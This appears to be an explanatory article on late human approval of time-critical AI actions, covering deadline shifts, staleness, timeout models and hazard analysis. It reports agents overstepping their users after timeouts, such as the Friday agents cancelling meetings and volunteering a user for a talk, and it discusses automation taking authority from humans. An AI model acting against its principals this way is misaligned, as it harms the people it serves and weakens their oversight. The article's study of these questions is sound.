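# Late human approval of time-critical AI actions

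## What makes an approval too late

In human-in-the-loop approval, an AI system plans an action, shows the plan to a person and waits for approval before acting. A coding assistant may do this before deleting files, and a drone before flying a new route. Developers use this arrangement because the person may have information that the system lacks, and because somebody has to answer for the result. An action that the system suggests but will not take without approval is a *proposal*, and the person who decides on it is the operator.

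Human approval works well when nothing changes during the wait. A draft email, for example, is as good at five o'clock as it was at noon. But an order at a quoted price or a route ahead of a storm is good only for a while, and approval after that is useless. It can also do harm if the system then carries out a plan that no longer fits the situation.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual pattern for long-running tasks, in which the agent pauses, notifies a person by email or Slack, and resumes when the approval arrives. Under its rule for involving a person, the agent should do so when the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a budget. The rule does not cover how long the action will stay useful, so an agent could follow it without telling the person when it needs an answer.

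### One request, step by step

Suppose that a flood has trapped a family on a roof. At 14:00 a rescue drone proposes a route to them across open water. The forecast has strong gusts reaching the crossing at 14:09, and the drone cannot fly safely in them. So 14:09 is the *plan expiry*, the moment when the conditions that a proposed plan relies on stop holding. The crossing takes 3 minutes 50 seconds, and an approval needs another 10 seconds to reach the drone over a poor radio link. The latest moment at which an approval still leaves enough time for the action to work is the *approval deadline*, and simple subtraction gives it:

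approval deadline = plan expiry − transmission time − execution time

14:05:00 = 14:09:00 − 0:10 − 3:50

The *time available* is whatever remains between now and the approval deadline. When the drone sends its request, that is five minutes.

How much to subtract for execution depends on the action. The drone needs calm air until it has finished crossing. A click needs the button to be there only at the instant of the click, so its execution time is close to zero. In chemical plants and power stations, many minutes or even hours may pass between a control action and most of its effect, according to a chapter on supervisory control from the National Academies. An operator in such a plant could approve a correction long before plan expiry and still be too late.

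On the operator's side, the request goes through several steps before anything flies.

| Step | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 14:00:00 | The drone sends its route for approval |
| Displayed | 14:00:05 | The route appears on the operator's screen, marked "approve by 14:05" |
| Noticed | 14:00:40 | The operator, who has been talking to a boat crew, sees it |
| Understood | 14:01:30 | She has worked out where the route goes |
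| Decided | 14:03:30 | After asking the boat crew about power lines, she presses "approve" |
| Transmitted | 14:03:40 | The approval reaches the drone |
| Executed | 14:07:30 | The drone completes the crossing |

The *response time* runs from sending the request to receiving the person's decision, including any time the request goes unnoticed. The control station receives her decision at 14:03:30, so the response time is three and a half minutes. This excludes sending the decision on to the drone, because the deadline already allows for that transmission. An approval is on time if the response time is no longer than the time available when the request is sent. By that test, she has 90 seconds to spare.

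A response time doesn't show how long the operator spent reviewing the request. An operator who notices a request at once and studies it for three minutes has nearly the same response time as one who leaves it unread for three minutes and approves it at a glance, but only the first has checked anything. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, calls for measuring approval latency where a person must approve the agent's actions, along with the rates at which reviewers edit and reject proposals. For more autonomous agents that hand a task over to a person, the framework separates the time to acknowledgment from the time to competent control, and also counts what the agent does during the delay. It warns that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its configuration suggests.

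Suppose the wind changes just after the drone sends its request, so that the gusts will reach the crossing at 14:06 instead of 14:09. The same subtraction puts the approval deadline at 14:02, leaving two minutes instead of five, but the operator's screen does not update. She does exactly what the table describes and presses "approve" at 14:03:30, believing she has 90 seconds to spare when the deadline passed 90 seconds ago. If the drone sets off, it will spend the last 90 seconds of its crossing in the gusts.

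A *deadline shift* is a change in the approval deadline after the system has sent the request. In the example, the deadline shifts because the plan's expiry time moves earlier. A headwind that slowed the crossing by three minutes would have caused the same shift, even with the gusts still due at 14:09. A slower radio link would also make the deadline earlier. The reason the new deadline never reaches the screen is a matter for hazard analysis.

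The words "approve by 14:05" are an *urgency signal*, a cue that shows the operator how soon they must answer. Some systems also use *escalation*, which makes the request more noticeable or sends it to another person as the deadline approaches. Both depend on the deadline recorded in the software. An alarm set for one minute before the recorded deadline would sound at 14:04, two minutes after the real deadline of 14:02.

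### Three kinds of lateness

The simplest way for an approval to be too late is to miss a known deadline, as would have happened if the wind had stayed the same and the operator had approved at 14:06. Researchers have measured this failure most cleanly in software agents that operate a computer screen with no person in between. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tested the same agent on the same task under three conditions. In the frozen condition, the interface stopped changing until the agent responded. In the live condition, it kept changing. In the replay condition, it also kept changing, but the test accepted any action that had been valid for the agent's initial observation. When the task was to respond to a notification that vanished after 4 seconds, the agent chose the correct target but took 5.3 seconds, so it succeeded in every frozen and replay trial and failed in every live one.

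*Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) examines the same problem at a smaller scale, with a window of 600 milliseconds. The agent's ordinary cycle of looking, reasoning and acting took a median of 567 milliseconds, leaving almost no margin. Starting early did not help if the agent still had to generate its answer inside the window. When a tree of possible decisions was prepared beforehand, the agent only had to choose among them, which took about 325 milliseconds. Human operators take seconds or minutes. Neither experiment included one, so the results don't show how often people miss deadlines. They do distinguish whether a judgment is good from whether it comes in time, which is harder to do with a person.

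The drone operator's case is a silent deadline shift, which is a different failure because her speed was not the problem. She understood the route by 14:01:30. If she had known about the new deadline, she could have approved the route then, or declined it because there was no time to ask about power lines. Instead, she spent two minutes on a sensible check, and her screen showed that she had time for it. Training her to respond faster would not fix this, and might lead her to skip the check on days when the wind does not change.

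An approval can also be stale, meaning that the plan no longer fits the situation even though the operator answered promptly. Suppose floating debris covers the landing spot at 14:00:30 and the operator approves at 14:01. She has met both the old deadline and the one the wind imposed, but the plan expired at 14:00:30. Because transmission and execution take four minutes, she would have had to approve by 13:56:30, before the drone made its request, so an urgency signal would not have helped.

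*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) gives a formal definition of staleness for agents that use a computer. Let v(a, s) equal 1 if action a is valid on screen s, and 0 if it is not. An action is stale when

v(a, screen observed) > v(a, screen at the time of acting)

Since v is either 0 or 1, the inequality holds only when the action was valid at first and invalid later, so a plan that was wrong from the start does not count as stale. The definition fits the drone equally well if the state of the river replaces the state of the screen.

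An action can meet its response deadline and still fail because it is based on an outdated observation. In another task from *One Step, Four Clocks*, a trading signal reversed after 2 seconds. The agent met the response deadline, but its success rate fell from 100% in the frozen and replay conditions to 0% in the live one. The success rate fell by the same amount in a task with a moving balloon. The experimenters then fixed the timing of the whole sequence, from the model call to the arrival of the click, and varied only which observation supplied the click's coordinates. The age of that observation alone could determine whether the click succeeded. A system that checks only whether an approval arrives on time will therefore accept some approvals of actions based on outdated observations.

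These failures can overlap. The approval the drone receives at 14:03:40 is late because of a silent shift, and by then the plan is also stale. Asking what would have prevented the harm helps to tell the failures apart. A faster answer prevents a missed deadline, and an updated screen would have prevented the operator's mistake in the wind example. The remedy for staleness is *revalidation*, which means checking, after approval and before execution, that the plan still fits current conditions.

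*Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer between AI agents and the actions they request, requires revalidation. A deferred action waits until a person approves or rejects it, a time limit expires, or new information arrives about the system's state or policy. Approval only updates the recorded state, and the software then evaluates the action again to decide whether to authorize it. In the drone's case, this second evaluation would stop the crossing at 14:03:40 if the recorded state included the new wind forecast, but otherwise the route would pass again.

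*Approved Too Late* (2026) examines how long an approval stays valid in self-adaptive systems, which monitor and adjust their own operation, when the approver is a language model. It compares the problem to a familiar kind of software fault, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. According to the paper, earlier methods recheck information, outside conditions or evidence of authority, but no known method estimates how long an approval stays valid while the controlled system keeps changing. If that is right, designers have little guidance when they decide how old an approval may be. Human approval raises the same problem, usually with a longer gap between looking and acting.

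### Consent, exception and the time to veto

So far, silence has meant refusal, but a system can also treat it as approval. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA memorandum on airliner cockpit design, Billings (1991) distinguished two ways for a pilot to manage an automatic system. In *management by consent*, the system acts only after a person agrees. His example was the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an enabling action. This was the first instance he knew of in aircraft automation. In *management by exception*, the system acts unless a person objects in time. Flight management computers already flew whole routes this way, changing course only when the pilots entered and enabled a change.

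Billings found consent attractive because it keeps pilots involved and lets them stop an action that is wrong at that moment. But he insisted that the consent be informed, and he called for research on how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. An operator whose screen shows the wrong deadline has not given informed consent in any useful sense, even if she has studied the route carefully.

The A320 also shows that the situation keeps changing while a system waits for consent. If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft flies on level, past the point where the descent should have begun. Every system that waits for an answer does something in the meantime, whether or not anybody designed that behavior. The *timeout* is the moment, set by the system, when it stops waiting, and the *default on timeout* is what it does if nobody has answered by then. The timeout may differ from the approval deadline.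 If the drone waits ten minutes before timing out, its request will still appear open on the screen long after an approval has become useless.

Engineers often place these arrangements on the levels of automation scale from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In the wording that later authors usually quote, the computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six, it allows the person a limited time to veto before acting by itself. Level five is management by consent, and level six is management by exception with a time limit. The scale does not specify how long that limit should be.

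Shortening the veto period can prevent a late approval but leave the operator too little time to veto. Suppose the drone operates at level six and keeps the timer on board. With a five-minute veto period, it leaves at 14:05 and, after the wind changes, flies in gusts from 14:06 until it lands at 14:08:50, unless it revalidates the route first. With a one-minute period, it leaves at 14:01 and lands at 14:04:50, before the gusts. But the operator does not understand the route until 14:01:30, when the drone is already over the water. Because a veto takes 10 seconds to reach the drone, her last chance to object is at 14:00:50, ten seconds after she first notices the request. If there were a power line on the route, she would learn of it too late to stop the flight.

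In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred consent, most often because it left them in control. Their preference shifted toward exception when time pressure and workload were high and when the task was less critical. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) also favor consent for military command systems, except when almost no time remains. They argue that it keeps operators engaged and less prone to accept whatever the machine recommends.

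This agreement leaves a gap for cases like a flooded village, where time is short and the action is highly critical, because the survey's findings conflict there. The survey also recorded what pilots prefer and did not measure outcomes, while Cowen and Williams offer an argument and a plan for experiments. This evidence therefore doesn't settle whether operators do better when they give up consent under time pressure. The answer must depend partly on how much harm a wrong action does compared with a late one.

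## Mathematical models of how long to wait for a person

A system that asks for consent may get a better decision than it could make alone, but the decision may come too late. One detailed attempt to calculate this trade-off grew out of Electric Elves, a system of software agents that researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute began using in 2000 to manage their own meetings. Each person had an agent, called Friday, that could tell colleagues its user was running late, postpone a meeting, volunteer its user to give a talk, or order lunch. Friday tracked its user's location but often could not determine whether they would arrive on time, so sometimes it had to ask.

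*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) reports that each Friday agent at first learned two sets of rules from its user's past choices, one for selecting an action and one for deciding whether to ask the user first. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, so the other attendees would sit in the meeting room without knowing whether the missing person was coming.

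The group then set a timeout of five minutes, after which Friday acted alone. Performance improved, but the system made some serious mistakes when it ran around the clock. Pynadath's Friday received no answer in time and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Also after a timeout, Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. Another time, it cancelled his meeting with the division director. Another Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

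The researchers link the timeout only to the research meeting and the presentation. They attribute the cancelled meeting with the director to a rule that Friday had generalized too far from its training examples. Each of the 50 postponements correctly followed a learned rule, but the rule did not account for the growing nuisance to everyone else.

A fixed five-minute limit could hardly have suited every request. Users took an average of five minutes to answer a dialog box at their workstation, an hour to answer on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether to give a talk. If response times were exponentially distributed, as the researchers assumed, the chance of answering before the timeout was 63% for a user at a workstation and 8% for a user with only a handheld device.

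### Asking, acting and buying time

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human and A gives it to the agent. D gains time by changing the arrangements with other people, for example by telling them that a meeting will start 15 minutes late. A number in parentheses is the longest wait in minutes. The original Friday followed H, and the version with a timeout followed H(5)A. An agent following H(5)DH(10)A would wait up to five minutes for the human to decide, gain some time, wait up to ten more minutes and then decide alone if there was still no answer.

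To compare strategies, the model uses these quantities:

- h(t) and a(t) are the expected values of a decision by the human and by the agent at time t. They include the harm from possible mistakes.
- p(t) describes how likely the human is to answer at time t.
- W(t) is the cost of having made no decision by time t, such as the time that colleagues waste in a meeting room. It never falls, and after some point it stops rising.
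- D moves the schedule back by v minutes at a price of c.

The expected utility of a strategy is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For an agent that acts immediately, it is

EU(A) = a(0) − W(0)

For an agent that asks and takes over at time T, it is

EU(H(T)A) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) [h(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) [a(T) − W(T)]

where S(T) is the probability that nobody has answered by T. The integral covers all the moments at which an answer might arrive, and the last term covers silence. Without a timeout, the integral runs on indefinitely and the last term disappears.

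If the agent buys time at moment d, the total cost of reaching a later moment t without a decision becomes

W(d) + [W(t − v) − W(d − v)] + c

The first term is the cost that has already built up, and the term in brackets is the cost that builds up afterwards, as if the clock had gone back v minutes. If Friday waits until exactly three o'clock to postpone a three o'clock meeting by 15 minutes, the next five minutes add only as much cost as the five minutes from 2:45 would have. For a strategy that asks, postpones, keeps asking and finally acts alone, the sum of the two terms replaces W at every moment after d.

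### The drone's request in numbers

The flood drone from the previous section offers a simpler case, because waiting costs nothing until the approval deadline and then the plan becomes worthless. All the numbers here are fictional. The operator's decision is worth 10, the drone's own decision is worth 4, and an expired plan is worth 0. The drone can act alone at any moment up to the deadline. The operator's response time has an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 minutes, so the probability of silence after T minutes is

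S(T) = e^(−T/4)

With a deadline five minutes away, S(5) = e^(−1.25) = 0.287. The operator therefore answers in time with probability 0.713. If the drone asks and then acts alone at the deadline, the expected value is

0.713 × 10 + 0.287 × 4 = 7.13 + 1.15 = 8.3

Acting immediately would be worth only 4, so it makes sense to ask. If the wind forecast then changes and leaves two minutes, the probability of silence at the deadline rises to S(2) = e^(−0.5) = 0.607, and the chance of a timely answer falls to 0.393.

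| What the drone does with two minutes left | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Asks, then acts alone at minute 2 | 0.393 × 10 + 0.607 × 4 | 6.4 |
| Asks, but leaves the timeout at minute 5 | 0.393 × 10 + 0.607 × 0 | 3.9 |
| Asks, buys 3 minutes for 1 if nobody has answered by minute 2, then acts alone at minute 5 | 0.713 × 10 + 0.287 × 4 − 0.607 × 1 | 7.7 |
| Asks with an alert that halves the mean response time, then acts alone at minute 2 | 0.632 × 10 + 0.368 × 4 | 7.8 |

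The shorter deadline reduces the expected value by 1.9, and failing to update the timeout reduces it by another 2.4. After minute 2, the operator can only approve an expired plan, and by minute 5 the drone's own action is worthless too. The resulting expected value of 3.9 is slightly less than the 4 the drone would get by never asking. An outdated timeout can therefore cancel the whole benefit of consulting a person who makes much better decisions.

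The drone could gain three minutes by moving to a closer launch point, which would use some battery charge. It moves only if the operator is still silent at minute 2, so the calculation subtracts 0.607 rather than 1. At that point, acting alone is worth 4. The operator answers within three more minutes with probability 1 − e^(−0.75) = 0.528, so continuing to wait is worth 0.528 × 10 + 0.472 × 4 = 7.2 before subtracting the value of the battery charge. The drone should therefore move if that charge is worth less than about 3.2.

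With the alert, the mean response time is 2 minutes and the chance of an answer by minute 2 is 1 − e^(−1) = 0.632. If the drone uses the alert and also gains time when necessary, the expected value rises to 9.1. But these figures assume that the operator decides just as well when hurried. If hurrying reduced the value of her decision from 10 to less than about 7.7, the alert on its own would do more harm than good.

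### When a timeout or a delay is worthwhile

Scerri and colleagues derive a condition for when an agent should eventually take over: at some moment, the expected loss from further waiting must exceed the advantage of the human's decision over its own. Therefore, if the loss from delay grows steadily and the person is equally likely to answer at any moment, an agent that was right to ask should wait forever.

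Suppose the drone's plan never expires, but each minute of waiting reduces the value of the outcome by 1. The mean wait is 4 minutes, so asking loses 4 on average, less than the 6 gained from a better decision. After an hour of silence, the mean remaining wait is still 4 minutes, so the drone should keep waiting. A timeout becomes useful when something changes during the wait, for example when a deadline approaches or the loss per minute increases.

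Buying time is worthwhile if it reduces the expected waiting cost by more than it costs to buy. In the researchers' example with exponential costs, it helps most when the person is neither very likely nor very unlikely to respond. The drone example follows the same pattern. With a mean response time of 4 minutes, the option to buy three minutes adds 1.3 to the expected value. If the mean were 30 seconds, the operator would nearly always have answered already, so the option would add only 0.09. If the mean were 20 minutes, the operator would probably still not have answered after the delay, and buying it would lower the expected value by 0.15.

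Any number of delays can be optimal, depending on response times, the penalty for waiting and the quality of each decision-maker's decisions. A complicated strategy does not always beat a simple one. When the researchers generated random problems with between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases. If the penalty for waiting rose slowly, the best strategy was usually to leave the decision with the best decision-maker, and if it rose quickly, to give that decision-maker a short time to answer and then act. The 70% figure depends on how the researchers built the problems, because every problem included an agent that could answer instantly but made worse decisions than anyone else, which favors asking first and taking over later.

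### From five minutes to a changing strategy

For the working system, the group used a Markov decision process, a model that specifies the situations an agent can be in, its possible actions and the probability of each result. Software can then calculate the best action in every situation. Friday's version had 2,800 states for each meeting, based on factors such as the user's location, the time left before the meeting and any earlier postponements. Friday could ask a user, wait, and then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if he was still in his office. An infinite penalty ruled out a fourth postponement.

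No single strategy had the highest calculated value in every case. For a small meeting with an active participant who was in the office, acting alone was worth 14.8, asking and then acting was worth 41.9, and adding a delay raised the value to 42.05. If the same participant was away from the department, a delay reduced the value from 31.4 to 28.0. For a large meeting with a passive participant who was away, asking first was worth no more than acting immediately. Asking and waiting indefinitely was worth −277 in the most favorable of these cases.

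Between June and December 2000, ten people used the system heavily, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the earlier serious failures happened again. The remaining mistakes were usually small, such as asking a user a few minutes too early. These results are encouraging, but the researchers were among the users and had no comparison group. They had also changed much more than the timeout, so it is unclear how much the timing contributed to the improvement.

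People also adapted to the software. Some arrived a minute or two early in case their Friday classed them as late and postponed the meeting. Users could also limit what Friday did, for example by forbidding it to move meetings to lunchtime or to act alone in the last five minutes before a meeting.

For some decisions, a simple timeout was enough. Friday also ran auctions to choose who would give the next research presentation, and the costs and pattern of bids varied little between auctions. The researchers replaced the full model with three lines of code that waited for a human decision and then closed the auction automatically. When tested on records of three past auctions, the two versions closed at similar times. In one, the full model closed the auction with 25% of the available time left, and the simple rule closed it with 26% left.

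The researchers also varied the penalty for postponing a meeting and found that the number of states in which Friday would ask its user was highest at intermediate penalties. When the penalty was very low, a mistaken delay did little harm, so Friday could decide alone. When it was very high, Friday could be confident that it should not postpone. The researchers describe this pattern as previously unreported. However, they counted states in a calculated policy rather than questions that users received, and some of those states may have arisen rarely.

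This result may not apply to every system that can delay a deadline. Postponing a meeting gave the user longer to answer, but it was also one of the possible answers to Friday's question. The drone's delay doesn't help settle whether the route is safe. If a three-minute delay carried no penalty, the drone would always take it and keep asking. If the penalty were too high, it would act alone at minute 2. So the drone becomes more autonomous as the penalty rises, and a low penalty does not also lead it to act alone.

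### Who decides during takeoff

Electric Elves could wait minutes or days, but a pilot whose engine fails during takeoff has only a second or two to respond. The correct response depends on a speed called V1, which the crew knows before the takeoff run starts. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1, and otherwise continue the takeoff and then make an emergency landing.

In those one or two seconds, the pilot has to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop, and, if so, begin to slow the aircraft. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a probability model of this decision. It starts when an engine failure alert appears, and the alert may be false. The pilot may misunderstand the situation, or may hesitate because they can't tell whether the alert is correct. The loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances. The model compares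 the expected loss when the pilot has authority with the expected loss when the computer has it.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how the answer can change with speed. Suppose the computer chooses wrongly 10% of the time, while the pilot chooses wrongly 2% of the time and hesitates 20% of the time. A wrong choice carries a penalty of 100. Hesitation carries a penalty of 5 far below V1, where plenty of runway remains, and 100 close to V1.

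| Who decides | Far below V1 | Close to V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.10 × 100 = 10 |
| Pilot | 0.02 × 100 + 0.20 × 5 = 3 | 0.02 × 100 + 0.20 × 100 = 22 |

The computer never hesitates, but it makes five times as many wrong choices as the pilot. The pilot is the better choice at low speed, and the computer is better near V1. Their expected losses are equal when the loss from hesitation is 40.

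Inagaki reaches a similar conclusion from the full model. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1. The computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate because it is unclear whether the engine has failed. Between these cases, the answer depends on the situation. Authority should therefore pass between pilot and automation, which he calls trading of authority. He had already argued in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (1995) that a human should not always have control of a complex system when safety is at stake. This contradicts a common principle of human-centered automation that a person must always keep final authority. Billings supported that principle.

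Trading authority based on speed differs from H(5)A, where the agent takes over because nobody has answered. Near V1, waiting for an answer could use up all the time available. An automatic system for avoiding ground collisions in combat aircraft is closer to Friday's approach. It warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot does not respond (Inagaki, 2005, *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*).

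Pilots may be able to keep authority throughout the takeoff, but according to Inagaki they would need a different display. The usual alert reads "Engine failure", which means stop before V1 and go after it, so the pilot has to interpret it at a critical moment. Inagaki says warnings of this kind do not effectively reduce accidents from rejected takeoffs, and he suggested showing "Go" or "Abort" instead. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) reports an experiment in which such messages worked better. But Inagaki reports that a better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as trading authority did.

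A simulation of a nuclear power plant offers some further support for acting without explicit consent. Inagaki describes how he and two colleagues modeled an operator and an automatic system closing off a coolant pipe after a steam generator tube ruptured. They compared a system that waited for approval, one that allowed a limited time for a veto, and one that acted and then informed the operator. The version with a veto had the shortest expected completion time, and the one that acted first put the least mental workload on the operator. The operators were simulated, so the results depend on how well the software represented human workload and reliability.

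### How much the assumptions matter

Both models need an estimate of how people respond. In their worked examples, Scerri and colleagues use an exponential distribution for response times, which they consider a reasonable approximation for users who move around during the day. It is less suitable for an operator who has to study a route, because it makes an answer more likely in the first few seconds than in any later period of the same length.

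Suppose the drone's operator needs at least 90 seconds to understand the route, and the rest of her response time is exponential with a mean of 2.5 minutes. Her overall mean is still 4 minutes. With a five-minute deadline, asking and then acting alone is worth 8.5, close to the earlier 8.3. With a two-minute deadline, it is worth only 5.1 instead of 6.4, because she could answer only in the last 30 seconds. Designers who assume the same average response time could therefore reach considerably different conclusions about an urgent request.

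People may also respond more slowly when speed matters most. Inagaki cites an argument by the engineer William Rouse that people have little attention to spare for an automated aid when they most need its help. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that sending a user many decisions at once makes a prompt answer to each less likely, but their model treats each decision separately. A drone operator with six requests waiting would therefore respond more slowly than the model predicts. If the same storm had caused all six requests, their deadlines might also be short.

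The next assumption is that the system knows its deadline. A meeting has a time in the calendar, and the crew calculates V1 before takeoff. But even V1 is easy to misread as the deadline for deciding. The US Federal Aviation Administration defines it as the highest speed at which the pilot must take the first action to stop, so the pilot has to decide earlier, just as the drone's approval deadline comes before the gusts arrive. OPSGROUP, an organization for people who work in flight operations, points out that V1 is not a decision speed. V1 also depends on the aircraft's weight, the weather and the runway. If a crew entered the wrong weight, the pilot and the computer would both use the wrong limit, and passing authority between them would not help.

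The drone's best timeout depends on its confidence in the deadline. Suppose the deadline is either two or five minutes away, and the drone must act without knowing which. A two-minute timeout has an expected value of 6.4 in both cases. A five-minute timeout has an expected value of 8.3 if the deadline is five minutes away and 3.9 if it is two. The longer timeout is better only if the drone assigns the longer deadline a probability of at least 56%. This calculation helps only if the designer has allowed for the possibility that the deadline will shift.

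Finally, the designer has to know how good the machine's decisions are. Suppose the drone gains 10 by choosing correctly and loses 10 by choosing wrongly. If it is right 70% of the time, its decision is worth 4 on average, as in the earlier calculations. If it is right only 40% of the time, its decision is worth −2, and it should let the plan expire when nobody answers. Electric Elves had a similar weakness: when the researchers varied the value of holding a meeting without the user, Friday's policy changed sharply in some ranges. The setting they chose was in a stable range, but they warn that small errors could matter more in other applications.

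Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, allow explicitly for machine errors. In one of their cases, the car ahead slows suddenly and the driver does not brake. The computer can issue a warning or brake automatically. The probability that each response prevents an accident is

warning: P(detects danger) × P(detects that driver is not braking) × P(driver responds)

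automatic braking: P(detects danger) × P(detects that driver is not braking)

With hypothetical probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.80, the warning prevents 75% of accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%. Braking can never do worse on this measure because it does not depend on the driver's response. But it does more harm when the computer is wrong, because unnecessary braking may cause a car behind to hit this one.

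How often the computer brakes unnecessarily depends on how rare real emergencies are. Suppose that one in every 10,000 situations in which the driver is not braking is a real emergency, and that the computer mistakes 0.1% of safe situations for dangerous ones. It would then brake unnecessarily about ten times for every time it braked correctly. The computer could reduce these errors by collecting more information before it decides, but Inagaki and Sheridan point out that this delays any warning and leaves the driver less time to respond. A system that waits until it is sure before asking for approval also leaves the person less time to respond.

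The probability that a person responds may also change after the machine makes a mistake. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, asked participants to rate their trust in automation that took safety actions without letting them intervene. Trust held steady when the automation was perfectly reliable but tended to fall when it was highly reliable but made occasional errors. Trust also fell when participants disagreed with the automation, even if the automation was right. The study did not measure response times, but a driver who distrusts the car may respond more slowly to its next warning, so a timeout that suited the driver's earlier response times could be too short.

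## Hazard analysis of requests that become urgent unnoticed

A well-chosen timeout helps little if the deadline changes and the person deciding isn't told. In the flood example, a new wind forecast moved the approval deadline from 14:05 to 14:02, but the operator's screen still showed 14:05. Engineers can start looking for problems like this before the system exists, using *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm.

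Older hazard analysis methods focus mostly on parts that fail. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that accidents also happen when every part meets its specification. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected a landing. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about this, but the software requirements did not include it. According to the handbook, the false signals caused the software to shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface.

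Nothing has to break in the flood example either. The radio works, the screen displays the deadline it received, and the operator reads it correctly. Leveson and Thomas teach a method for finding such problems, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which examines who or what gives each command and what information the command depends on.

### Finding a late approval in four steps

Analysts begin by listing the losses that the people responsible for the system refuse to accept. For the flood drone, these could be a death or injury, the loss of the drone, and a failure to help the family. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. One hazard is the drone being over the water in strong gusts. It might still get across, but in the worst case it will crash.

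The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram in which commands run downward and information runs upward. The operator is at the top and sends "approve" or "deny" to the planner, the software that works out the route and the deadline. The planner sends approved routes to the flight controller, which steers the drone. Proposals, positions and battery readings travel upward. Each controller, whether a person or a machine, acts on a *process model*, its picture of whatever it controls. Thomas (2013) writes in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* that accidents often occur when the process model is incorrect. The operator's process model includes the belief that she has until 14:05.

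Analysts then ask when each command in the diagram would create a hazard. In STPA, these cases are called *unsafe control actions* and fall into four types.

| How a command can be unsafe | "Approve" in the flood example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The operator leaves a safe route unapproved, and the family gets no help |
| The controller gives it when it creates a hazard | She approves a route that crosses a power line |
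| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | She approves at 14:03:30, after the deadline has moved to 14:02 |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Does not apply, because an approval is a single command |

The timing category covers a late approval, but analysts must still choose the deadline to measure it against. The operator's approval at 14:03:30 is 90 seconds before the deadline on her screen. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applied STPA to AI systems, found that the line between too early and too late often depended on the social and technical setting rather than on technical timing alone. An analyst who looked only at the operator's response time of three and a half minutes would find nothing wrong.

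The last step in STPA is to explain how each unsafe control action could happen. These explanations are called *causal scenarios*. For the drone, the analysts need to explain why a careful operator would approve a route 90 seconds after the deadline.

Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues analyzed almost the same arrangement in *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021). In their general design, software plans courses of action for several drones, and one operator approves or denies them. One unsafe control action they identify is an approval that comes so late that the plan no longer meets its objectives. In the first causal scenario they describe for it, the request was not time-sensitive when the software sent it but became so because the mission or the environment changed, and the system had no means of alerting the operator. They conclude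 that the system must alert the operator when a task becomes time-sensitive, but they do not say what kind of alert would work.

The full analysis contains 130 causal scenarios, which led to 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for designers. These totals do not measure how dangerous the system is, because the number of scenarios depends on how finely analysts divide the causes, and each scenario describes something that could happen without estimating how often.

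Leveson and Thomas distrust such estimates. They argue that a probability of failure makes sense for parts that fail at random, but software and people do not fail that way. Even for hardware, a calculated rate can be far off. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

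Different analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which applied STPA and two related methods to AI coding agents working inside an AI company. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison researchers have made, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more. But they are promoting the method, and finding more scenarios does not show that a system has fewer accidents.

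The analysis by Johnson and colleagues therefore shows that a silent deadline shift could cause late approval in systems of this design. It cannot show how common this is, or whether it has ever happened. Finding that out requires accident records and experiments.

### Where the news gets lost

To prevent a silent deadline shift, a designer has to know where new information about the deadline gets lost. In the flood example, the new forecast has to reach the drone, change the recorded deadline, appear at the control station, attract the operator's attention and correct her belief about how much time is left. It can get lost at any of these steps.

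Suppose the drone downloads a forecast every five minutes and last did so at 14:00. The forecast changes a few seconds later, so the drone will not receive the new one until 14:05, three minutes after the new deadline. Until then the planner calculates correctly from old data. If the drone downloaded a forecast every minute, it would have the new one by 14:01. A wind sensor on the drone might not help, because the air around it can stay calm until the gusts arrive.

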